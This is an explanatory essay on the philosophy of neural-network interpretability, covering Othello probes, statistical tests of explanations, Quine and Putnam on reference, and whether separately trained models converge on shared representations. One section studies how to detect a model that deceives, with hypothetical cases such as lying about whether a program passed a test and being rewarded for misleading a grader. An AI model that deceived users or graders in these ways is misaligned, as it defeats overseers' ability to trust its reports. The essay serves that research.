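Nanda and colleagues also steered the network by adding a square's "mine" direction to its activations, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without steering. But Li and colleagues had already achieved 0.12 by editing activations with their nonlinear probe for black and white, so we can't tell from successful steering which description is better.

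Other evidence does favour "mine" and "yours". The same vector makes a square "mine" on every turn, so the colour it gives the square alternates between black and white. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) adds that the rules for legal moves depend only on whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, so a network can predict legal moves without representing black and white.

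Even so, Nanda and colleagues doubt that their description is the only natural one. They imagine a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. We could say that the neuron represents distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly. The second description is more convenient because Newton's law uses the square, but they conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

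That conclusion doesn't mean the choice in Othello was arbitrary. Rotating or stretching the activation space can't make colour linearly readable, so the difference between the two sets of labels comes from the network and not from our choice of axes. But *c* and *t* together carry the same information as *m* and *t*. Calling "mine" the model's concept, and black merely something we can work out from it, assumes that a network's concepts are the variables its layers can read linearly. This assumption has some support, because each layer begins by multiplying the activations by a matrix. However, later steps are nonlinear and could recover the colours if the computation required them.

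*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the model's representation of the board is unique. For each square, the probe that classifies it as mine, yours or empty depends on a plane in activation space. After the researchers removed this plane and trained a new probe, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is no better than chance. This is good evidence that the layer had no second linear copy of the board. It doesn't show which pair of axes, if any, the network uses within the plane, because removing the plane removes every possible pair.

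The list of labels may not be final either. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that using a separate probe for each square overlooks that squares and colours are distinct concepts. "D3 is mine" might therefore combine a part for D3 with a part for "mine". Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computes the complete board, so it may sometimes use a simpler method that needs only part of the board.

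### Findings as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for chance matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, and that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. They would have to specify which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they measure error. The best explanation has the lowest average error over those questions. If several are equally good, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method found.

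Researchers should also test each finding against an explicit alternative. For a probe, one alternative is that it would have done as well on an untrained network. To test this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on many copies of the network with random weights. If the probes on *k* out of 100 copies score at least as high as the probe on the real network, the *p*-value is (*k* + 1)/101.

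The paper applies this test to BERT, an older language model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on random networks significantly only in the middle layers. A probe on a random network can score well because the network still passes on information about which words are in the text, and the words in a film review often reveal its sentiment. The sentiment probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that training produced a representation of sentiment in BERT, though BERT may still have one.

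Garg's alternative is a predictor that sees only simple features of the text, such as short runs of letters and words. It explains some well-known findings but not others. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social class from a chatbot's activations, with 94–98% accuracy. The text-only predictor reached 92–98%, because the people in these invented conversations repeatedly mentioned such details. Probes for whether a statement is true did much better than the text-only predictor. After training on comparisons between numbers, they were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while the text-only predictor was at chance.

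An explanation that beats an alternative of this kind may still not be the right one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit gives the right output when the other is set to 0, so we could explain the network using only *A* or only *B*. Choosing the smallest explanation doesn't help, because these two are the same size and the network is symmetrical. But if the input is 0 and we set *A* to 1, the output becomes 1, whereas the explanation using only *B* predicts 0, so we can reject it. Setting *B* to 1 instead rules out the explanation using only *A* in the same way, which leaves the explanation that includes both units.

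Extra questions like these can reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly but never increase it. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations. In Othello, the result also depends on which explanations we allow. "Mine" and "yours" fits much better than black and white if we allow only linear probes, but black and white fits almost as well if we allow small nonlinear ones. With those nonlinear probes, both do far better than a probe on a random network.

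The paper acknowledges that no choice of questions and allowed explanations is correct for every purpose, and requires only that researchers state theirs. It argues that realists, who believe that a network implements one particular algorithm, should accept this because they too need evidence that singles out that algorithm. But an explanation can be the only one that fits the evidence because the researcher considered very few. Realists would have to show that the explanations they considered included the network's own variables, which neither a probe nor a steering experiment can show.

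## Does structure settle what a representation is about?

Suppose we had found the variables a network actually uses and knew exactly how each one affects the others. Say one of its vectors becomes active when a text mentions rabbits, and makes words such as "burrow" more likely. We would know which vector the network uses and what it does, but saying that the vector stands for rabbits would be a further claim. W. V. O. Quine and Hilary Putnam each argued that the whole pattern of a word's use can leave open what the word refers to, and their arguments apply to vectors too.

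### Translating "gavagai"

Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language by watching its speakers. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in various situations and noting whether the speaker agrees. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of one, such as its ear. The speaker's answers therefore support the translation "undetached rabbit part" equally well.

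Quine argued that we can't settle whether "gavagai" means a whole rabbit or a rabbit part by pointing to the ear and then the foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The ear and the foot are different parts, so a yes would suggest that the word means the whole animal, but only if we have translated "is the same as" correctly. If the phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", someone talking about parts would also say yes.

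Quine held that facts about meaning must show up in how people are disposed to behave. Since the speaker's behaviour fits both translations, he concluded that there is no fact about which is right, not just that we cannot find it out. In practice, linguists choose "rabbit", though Quine saw no objective basis for that choice. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes the maxim he thought they follow, that a short expression probably refers to something lasting and fairly uniform that moves as a whole.

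Interpretability researchers can look beyond behaviour and check whether the rabbit vector feeds into the part of the network that counts things, since a count of rabbits would differ from a count of their parts. But Quine's reply also applies here, because someone who thinks the vector stands for rabbit parts can say that the network is counting the animals those parts belong to.

### Moving the labels

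Putnam's permutation argument makes this kind of adjustment systematic. Suppose a network has three vectors, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a relation *R* that holds from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*, but between no other pair. The obvious interpretation is that the vectors stand for foxes, rabbits and grass, and that *R* stands for eating. Now move each label along by one:

| | Obvious interpretation | Relabelled |
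|---|---|---|
| *a* | foxes | rabbits |
| *b* | rabbits | grass |
| *c* | grass | foxes |
| *R* | eats | eats* |

We define "eats*" as the relation that holds from rabbits to grass, from grass to foxes, and in no other case. On the obvious interpretation, *R*(*a*, *b*) means that foxes eat rabbits, which is true. After relabelling, it means that rabbits eat* grass, which is also true. *R*(*a*, *c*) changes from "foxes eat grass" to "rabbits eat* foxes", and both are false.

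Let π be any rearrangement of the things we are talking about. If a name referred to *x*, let it now refer to π(*x*), and change every relation to match, as in the proof behind Newman's objection. Ludușan (2018), in *Determinacy of Reference, Schematic Theories, and Internal Categoricity*, sets out the theorem that every sentence then keeps its truth value. Putnam used it to show that settling the truth of every sentence in a language would not settle what any of its names refers to.

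Donald Davidson gave a similar example, in which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. He thought choosing between this scheme and the usual one was as harmless as choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, as long as we stick to one. That seems right if we only want to keep track of which sentences are true, but it is less reassuring if we want to know whether a model is representing foxes or rabbits.

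### When every position is distinguishable

An automorphism is a relabelling that leaves every relation unchanged. In the game rock, paper, scissors, each move beats one other and loses to the third. If we replace rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, the relation "beats" does not change. If three vectors form a cycle like this, the cycle alone does not show which one represents rock. *Realistic structuralism's identity crisis* (Button, 2006) discusses the problem such cases pose for the view that mathematical objects are only positions in a structure, because the structure's relations do not distinguish these positions.

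The food chain's only automorphism is the one that leaves everything in place. Structures like this are called rigid, and each position in them has a unique description. For example, *a* is the only vector that bears *R* to something while nothing bears *R* to it. If we already know that *R* means "eats" and that the vectors stand for foxes, rabbits and grass in some order, only one interpretation fits, and in it *a* stands for foxes. Rigidity also helps researchers match two models' vectors without examples of matching pairs.

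But the relabelled interpretation fits the food chain too, because it also changes the meaning of *R*. The chain would also fit a grandmother, mother and daughter, with *R* meaning "is the mother of". Rigidity lets us distinguish the positions in a structure, but it doesn't determine what occupies them.

The same is true of much richer structures, such as the natural numbers. They are rigid, since 0 is the only number that comes after no other, 1 is the only number that comes directly after 0, and so on. Yet mathematicians can build them out of sets in different ways. John von Neumann's version of 2 is {∅, {∅}}, where ∅ is the empty set, and Ernst Zermelo's is {{∅}}. All the truths of arithmetic hold in both constructions. Many philosophers of mathematics conclude that arithmetic is only about positions in this structure, so it doesn't matter which sets fill them. Rabbits are animals and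 not just positions in a structure, so we can't say the same about them.

### Causes outside the network

Something besides structure therefore has to connect the vector with rabbits. Researchers often don't say what they think it is, but as Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, their views on this determine which evidence they treat as relevant.

Causation may help settle what a representation is about. Rabbits cause people to say "rabbit", whereas the area 100 miles south of Rome does not normally cause anyone to say "Rome". Button (2013) grants in *The Limits of Realism* that a causal requirement would considerably weaken Putnam's argument, although it is hard to say which causal connections count.

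Putnam's answer was that "causes" is just another word, which we can reinterpret along with the rest. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that this misunderstands the requirement, which is that causation connect the word to the thing, not merely that our sentence about causation come out true on some interpretation. Putnam's answer is also less of a problem when we are interpreting a model, because we state the requirement in our own language. If our own words referred to nothing in particular, we couldn't ask whether a vector stands for rabbits.

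Lewis preferred to limit reference to natural categories, as in the reply to Newman. This favours "rabbits" over "rabbits until 2030 and foxes afterwards". It helps less in deciding whether a representation is about deceiving someone or saying something false, since both are ordinary categories.

If content depends on causes outside a system, two systems with the same internal structure can represent different things. In Putnam's Twin Earth example, the clear liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, so the word "water" refers to a different substance there. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that interpretability researchers can either include facts about the environment or settle for a description that doesn't depend on them, such as "the clear liquid around here".

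A language model trained only on text has a further problem, because words rather than rabbits cause its activations. It is connected to rabbits indirectly, since people who have seen them wrote some of the text. But Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional. The vector might therefore stand for the word "rabbit" rather than the animal. Mollo and Millière (2023) relate this to an older question about whether the symbols in a computer program can have meaning of their own. Models that take in images or control robots are connected more directly to the world.

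### Room for error

Chalmers divides most theories of content according to two principles. On the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with or what causes it. On the use principle, what a state represents depends on its effects on later processing and behaviour. Probes mainly provide evidence about information, and steering mainly provides evidence about use. Few philosophers think either principle is enough on its own. The information principle works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy. The use principle handles abstract concepts better but often leaves several interpretations open.

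The simplest version of the information principle also makes error impossible, including Fodor's example of mistaking a horse for a dog in poor light. If the rabbit vector stands for whatever activates it, a text about hares can never activate it by mistake. But a representation can only be accurate if it could also have been inaccurate. A thermometer is informative because its reading is about the temperature, and we can compare the two and find the reading wrong.

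A theory based on similarity alone has the same difficulty, as Ruyant explains in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* An inaccurate map of a city is still a map of that city. Letting the user decide what a representation is about has the opposite problem. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing it, and that doesn't make it a bad map of Brussels. Similarly, calling a vector "honesty" and using it to monitor a model doesn't make the vector about honesty.

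Teleological theories allow for error because they base what a state represents on how it acquired its function. A frog snaps at small dark things that fly past. Frogs evolved this habit because such things were usually flies, so snapping at anything else is a mistake, even if it looks the same to the frog.

For a language model, training takes the place of evolution. Williams, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, counts an outcome as successful if outcomes of that kind helped produce or reinforce the behaviour. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, few people hear about it, and a model still gives Warsaw as the capital. If training rewarded the model only for predicting the next word, its answer is still a success, because most people would still write "Warsaw". But if human raters also rewarded it for true answers, the answer is now a mistake.

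Raters can only reward what they believe to be true. Where they are often wrong, training may reinforce answers that convince them, which makes it harder to say that the model's function is to be accurate.

### Correspondences that a model exploits

Shea's theory also gives structure a role. Structural correspondences are too common to determine content by themselves. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy without the frog representing asteroids. Williams sets two further conditions. Later processing must be sensitive to the relations between internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the external ones. Rats' place cells, which are active when the rat is in particular locations, may meet both conditions. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together,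 and in several models of route planning the rat uses this pattern to find short routes.

There is some evidence that language models meet the first condition. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found that a model answering a question about Poland's capital added a vector to its activations, which changed "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector on other prompts could change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only made the right capital more likely. Williams suggests that the model may be using the offset between countries and capitals, in which case the relation between the vectors matters, not just each vector separately.

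The second condition is harder to test, because the way people use words often mirrors the world. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the similarities between language models' activations for colour words somewhat match the similarities between the colours themselves. This match could be a side effect of the models learning how people use the words.

Williams proposes adjusting the two correspondences separately. They can differ, for example if "Australia" appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Researchers could move a model's activations closer to the real pattern of countries and capitals, then closer to the pattern of word use, and see which change more improves the model's performance on whatever its training rewarded.

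Yida Chen and colleagues came close to this experiment. They found that pushing a model's activations away from a city's true coordinates made the model worse at naming the city's country. But they judged the answers by whether they were true, although the models had been trained only to predict text, and they did not test the rival correspondence.

This account gives a reason to reject Putnam's relabelling. The relabelled food chain matches the vectors as well as the real one does, but it doesn't explain why the network gives good answers about animals. Smithson's reply to Newman also relied on explanation, and both replies go beyond structure. This one needs facts about the model's training and the world it deals with.

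### Interpreting a model as an agent

Davidson and Lewis studied content by considering how to interpret a whole person instead of single words. Davidson's interpreter must work out what someone means and what they believe at the same time, from the sentences they hold true in different circumstances. The interpreter can do this by following the principle of charity, which means assuming that the speaker is rational and has mostly sensible beliefs. Lewis imagined interpreting a man called Karl, but his interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl.

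Chalmers proposes doing the same for AI, starting from a model's weights, activations, history and environment. The goal is to find its propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Finding concepts is not enough, because if *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It could have either as a goal, or merely be supposing it.

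Ideally, researchers would have a running log of these attitudes. During a game of chess, it might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Current methods can't produce such a log. Sparse autoencoders list active concepts but don't show how they combine. Jiahai Feng and colleagues built probes that detect names and countries and work out which ones the model has linked, so they can recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But these probes find only the kinds of proposition the researchers chose in advance, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probing from beliefs to goals.

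Some philosophers doubt that such goals exist. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that language models cannot plausibly have the intentions that meaning requires. Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by using a broader notion of a goal, which applies even to a thermostat.

Assuming that a system is rational rules out many interpretations, but not all. If someone calls emeralds "blue", they may mean *green* by the word, or they may be wrong about emeralds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson thought that no fact about the world determines which interpretation is correct. Lewis expected interpretations that met all his requirements to differ only mildly.

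A third possibility when a model says something false is that it is lying. Lewis requires an interpreter to treat Karl as truthful, that is, as willing to assert only what he thinks is very probably true. Anyone checking a model for deception can't make that assumption.

### Deception and what accompanies it

Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that they labelled "sycophancy". Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may reflect how the model is behaving and not what it is representing. A vector that is active whenever a model lies raises the same question. It could also be tracking something that usually accompanies lying. Different cases separate some of the possibilities:

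| Case | Is the model deceiving the user? | Is its statement false? | Is the text about deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lies about whether a program passed a test | Yes | Yes | No |
| It makes an honest mistake about a date | No | Yes | No |
| It gives a true answer worded to mislead | Yes | No | No |
| It accurately summarises a fraud trial | No | No | Yes |

If researchers use only lies and honest, true answers, falsehood and deception always occur together, so a probe for falsehood will look like a probe for deception. Researchers can tell the two apart by including honest mistakes and misleading truths, which each have only one of the two properties.

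Even these cases may not settle what the vector represents, because representations can be wrong. If the vector is inactive when the model gives a true but misleading answer, it may represent falsehood, or it may represent deception and have failed to activate. Researchers therefore also need to know how the model uses the vector.

If a user announces that they will assume the opposite of whatever the model says, a model that wants to mislead them should tell the truth, while a model that merely tends to say false things should keep saying them. So if the vector stands for a goal of deceiving the user, strengthening it should make false statements more likely in ordinary conversations and true ones more likely in this one. This follows from the principle that a system acts in ways it believes will bring about what it wants, which Chalmers considers part of having beliefs and desires. A negative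 result would be less informative, since the model might have the goal but fail to work out that telling the truth would serve it here.

A model's training can distinguish between properties that always occurred together. Suppose the false statements a model made during training were exactly the ones that misled the grader. The model was rewarded because the grader believed these statements, not because they were false. On a teleological theory, the vector would therefore represent misleading the grader rather than saying something false. But if the grader rewarded every convincing answer, whether true or false, the vector's function might be to win approval, and deception would be only one way of doing so.

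Some rival labels are harder to separate. In the frog example, Williams leaves open whether the frog's target is flies or nutritious objects, since both help to explain why the habit evolved. An experimenter could still present one without the other by offering the frog a fly with no nutritional value. But nobody can produce a rabbit without undetached rabbit parts, so no experiment of this kind can separate "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit parts", and both labels lead to the same predictions about when the vector will be active.

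## Does agreement between models show that their concepts are real?

An apparent rabbit vector in one model could be an accident of that model's random starting weights, or of the method researchers used to find it. An accident is harder to believe if they find a matching vector in a dozen models that different people trained on different data. The argument from convergence is that separately trained models would be unlikely to learn the same representations unless those representations tracked something outside any one model. It resembles Putnam's argument that a badly mistaken theory could predict well only by a miracle.

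The strength of the argument depends on what the models agree about and what else they have in common. Two models could agree on which texts are similar while using quite different variables. They could also agree only because they were trained on the same websites.

### From curve detectors to Plato

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", a claim they called universality. Their main example was a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. They found such neurons in four image models with different architectures, and in models trained on photographs of places instead of the usual labelled images of objects. They suggested that if the strongest form of universality held, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of visual features.

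Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal and explained why finding correlated neurons in different models would not be enough. A neuron for fur and a neuron for dogs' bodies would usually be active on the same photographs, although they respond to different things. To rule this out, researchers would have to study each neuron closely, then check that the same pattern of weights connects the matching features in every model. Curves are also an easy case, since almost every photograph contains some.

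In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, a broader claim about whole representations. It holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they have different objectives and learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms. In the hypothesis, pictures and texts are the shadows, and the world that produced them takes the place of the forms.

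A vision model and a language model have no inputs or axes in common, so Huh and colleagues compared which items are close together in each model. For each of 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, they found the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten nearest captions in the language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. Unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours, because each list contains 10 of the 1,023 other items. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models, and this trend was the main evidence for the hypothesis.

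The overlap was small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured it as 0.135 for one vision model and one language model, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten.

### Correcting for chance

Some similarity scores increase with the size of the models even if the models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons, the models' width and depth. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score, compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in another. It gives unrelated random vectors a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions (the width). Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models get more chances to match by luck.

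To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times gave a threshold that chance alone would rarely exceed. They then rescaled each real score:

corrected score = (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

counting anything below the threshold as zero.

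Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction. The correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

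But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction can also hide a real trend. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.30, and the highest score that any of its layers gets by chance is 0.10. The corrected score is (0.30 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.22. A larger model's best layer scores 0.40, but another of its layers spreads its activations over many more dimensions and scores 0.30 by chance. That layer sets the threshold, so the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.14. The larger model then looks less similar than the small one, even if chance contributes very little to its best layer's score.

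Shi and colleagues found that the correction turned an upward trend with size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85) in the LLaMA-1 family of language models. The correction did not reverse the trend when they fixed the layer in advance and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had. Shi and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether models are converging on distances as well as neighbours.

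### Larger collections of images

Koepke and colleagues tested the other part of the evidence, the overlap between the models' nearest neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be whatever other vehicle is available, so both models will pick it. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices differ even though both are sensible.

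When the collection grew to 15 million images, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision models and those in language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Collection size alone does not explain the fall, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. But when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap between vision and language models stayed about the same at every size. The two kinds of model seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

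One possible explanation is that captions leave out most of what is in a picture. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with caption length until about 100–250 words. At that point, agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of that between two vision models when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects a few broad differences between inputs, but only 51–58% when measured by a method that ranks all the distances. The upward trend in the original study also did not continue with language models stronger than any it had included, at least when the researchers judged strength by tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

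Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to the change of scale, since matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than matching ten out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues accept that the test is finer, but point out that identical representations would pass it at any scale.

Other choices of measure also affect the answer. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports convergence beyond local neighbourhoods, using the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little information beyond neighbour overlap. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) notes that some language models represent different captions of the same scene much more consistently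 than other models do. Correcting for this changes which language models look most similar to vision models and how similarity appears to depend on model size.

There is good evidence that vision and language models share broad categories, but only weak evidence that they are approaching a single detailed representation.

### Translation without matching examples

Agreement is much closer between models that all process text. An embedding model turns a text into a single vector, which search engines and other programs use to find similar texts. Two embedding models can give the same text unrelated vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, which translates one model's vectors into another's without being given both models' vectors for any text.

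They trained each translator on a million vectors from each of two models, using different texts for the two sets. The translator sends both sets into a shared space and from there into the other model's space. Its training rewards three main things:

- a second network, trained to spot translations, can't tell them from the target model's real vectors
- translating a vector into the other space and back returns the original
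- translation preserves the dot products between vectors, and so how similar each text is to the others.

Jha and colleagues tested each translator by translating the vector for a new text and finding the nearest of 8,192 real vectors from the target model. Among five text models, the nearest vector belonged to the right text 82–100% of the time, depending on the pair. Some of these pairs were easy because three of the models were built from the same base network, BERT, and their vectors could be matched almost perfectly without translation. But the range was the same for pairs with different base networks, where matching without translation almost never worked.

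The method sometimes fails. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training texts, accuracy fell to 1% for the worst pairs of models. It ranged from 0% to 72% for translations to or from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. For one pair of models, reducing the number of vectors from one side to 50,000 lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, and reducing it to 10,000 lowered accuracy to 1%.

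These results show that structure alone can be enough to match two models. The translator had no matching pairs to learn from, so it had to rely on the shapes of the two sets of vectors. This can work only if the shapes are rigid, like the food chain. If each set were spread evenly over a sphere, every rotation would fit equally well, and the translator could not identify the right one. Newman's objection does not apply, because the match could have failed on new texts.

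Structure alone did not reveal what the texts were about, however. Jha and colleagues could infer the topics of tweets and the diseases in patient records only because they could run the names of topics and diseases through the second model and compare the resulting vectors with the translated ones. With only the two sets of vectors, they could have matched the sets without learning what any vector meant.

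### Natural latents

Experiments can only show that particular models agree. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that guarantee agreement. They start from Quine's point that two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal variables, and ask which variables would still translate from one model to the other.

Suppose a machine prints leaflets with two pages. It tosses a coin to choose English or French, then fills each page with random words from that language, enough to make the language obvious. The language is a latent variable, meaning one that helps to explain the observations without being one of them. It meets two conditions:

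- **Mediation:** once we know the language, reading one page tells us nothing more about the other. If the pages are *X*₁ and *X*₂ and the latent variable is Λ, then *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ.
- **Redundancy:** either page alone is enough to work out the language, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. They prove that we can work out its value from any other variable that meets the mediation condition. In the example, suppose someone else's model explains the leaflets with a different variable, and one of its values does not determine the language. Even after learning that value, we could infer from a French first page that the second page is French too. The pages would not be independent given that value, so the variable would fail the mediation condition. Any variable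 that meets the condition must therefore determine the language.

Conversely, natural latents are the only variables that we can work out from every possible choice of latent variable. Someone could use the entire first page as their latent variable, because once we know what it says, reading it again tells us nothing new about the second page. They could equally use the second page. If we can work out a variable from every possible choice, we must therefore be able to work it out from either page alone, which is the redundancy condition.

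Therefore, two natural latents for the same pages determine each other. They can differ only in how we label their values, such as calling English 0 and French 1 or the other way round.

Most real examples are approximate. In a gas that has settled to a steady state, we can estimate the temperature from any reasonably large region. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region from those in a distant region. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

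Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version of the theorem. In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The second majority nearly always matches the first, so knowing the second leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, where a fair toss has 1 bit. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias, which mediates between the batches, leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

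But natural latents don't always exist. If each batch is a single toss, all four combinations of heads and tails can occur, so only a constant can be worked out from each toss separately. A constant can't explain the dependence between the tosses, which arises because the first gives some information about the bias and therefore about the second. So no variable meets both conditions exactly.

The theorem also assumes that both models make the same predictions about the observations, divide the observations into the same parts, and have variables that fully explain the connection between those parts. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition, which they do not prove, is that a system will represent natural latents if it has to pass information through a narrow channel, since these latents contain no more than the prediction requires. A network whose internal variable was the whole first page would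 satisfy the theorem without a separate variable for the language.

### Shared data and shared methods

Even where models agree, the reason may be shared human interests rather than the world itself. Most large models learn from text and images that people put on the internet. People photograph and write about what interests them, so a vision model and a language model might both have a category for cars because people care about cars.

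Language models could agree because they fit the same text, whatever it was about. If two models had identical outputs, their final-layer vectors would normally have to match up to a linear map, even if the training text were fiction. Landau and Keren therefore separate two claims in the Platonic hypothesis. The first, that models are converging on a shared statistical description of what produces their data, may be true. The second, that they are converging on a single underlying reality, requires an account of what determines a representation's content. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) similarly accepts that languages, images and sounds share a structure, but rejects the Platonic explanation as metaphysically implausible.

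Shared methods could also explain some of the agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found that networks with random weights were more similar to each other than trained ones were. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows that the training procedure can also produce agreement. When two simplified networks with no nonlinear steps learn by stochastic gradient descent, every layer of one ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, up to a rotation, even if the networks have different sizes and learned from different data. Most equally accurate solutions lack this property, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the agreement.

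The best reply to the objection about data is that the world shapes what people write, along with their interests. People write about rabbits partly because there are rabbits, so even if models agree because they were trained on human data, that agreement may still depend on what the world is like. The two explanations differ only where the data are misleading, as they might be about Australia's capital. In such cases, models trained on the same text could all learn the same wrong pattern. Researchers would have to check the models against the facts, because comparing them with each other can't reveal a mistake they share.

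The finding about random networks also leaves open that trained networks could agree for a different reason. Untrained networks may be similar only because they pass on the words in the text, as the random copies of BERT did, and training changes both networks a great deal. But a high similarity score, like a high probe score, means little without a comparison to untrained networks.

### Different concepts at different scales

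Physics provides another reason to doubt that capable models will all arrive at the same concepts. Someone designing spectacles can treat light as rays, but explaining the fringes near a bright focus requires waves. To define the entropy of a gas, physicists usually have to choose how finely to divide the possible states of its molecules, and in classical physics the properties of the molecules do not determine that choice. If physicists need different concepts for different scales, a model trained on protein structures might share few concepts with one trained on photographs.

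Natural latents suggest a partial reply. They depend on which parts of the world we want to predict from which others, so different questions can have different natural latents. To predict one region of a gas from a distant region, we need the gas's temperature, but to predict a molecule's next collision, we need positions and speeds. Our choice of question may reflect our interests, but the answer to a given question doesn't depend on them. This reply also applies even though temperature has no single physical basis. A box of light contains no molecules, but it has a temperature that distant parts of the box can share.

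On this view, concepts can be objective even though models need not all converge on one representation. Two models that answer different questions may share very few variables, and both may be right.

### Relations and individual features

Most of the evidence for convergence concerns relations between inputs, such as which texts are close together. Two models can match exactly on these relations and share no individual features. For example, if one model's vectors are a rotated copy of the other's, each input has the same neighbours in both models, the CKA score is perfect, and a translator could convert one set of vectors into the other without error. But a property that has its own coordinate in one model may be spread over several in the other.

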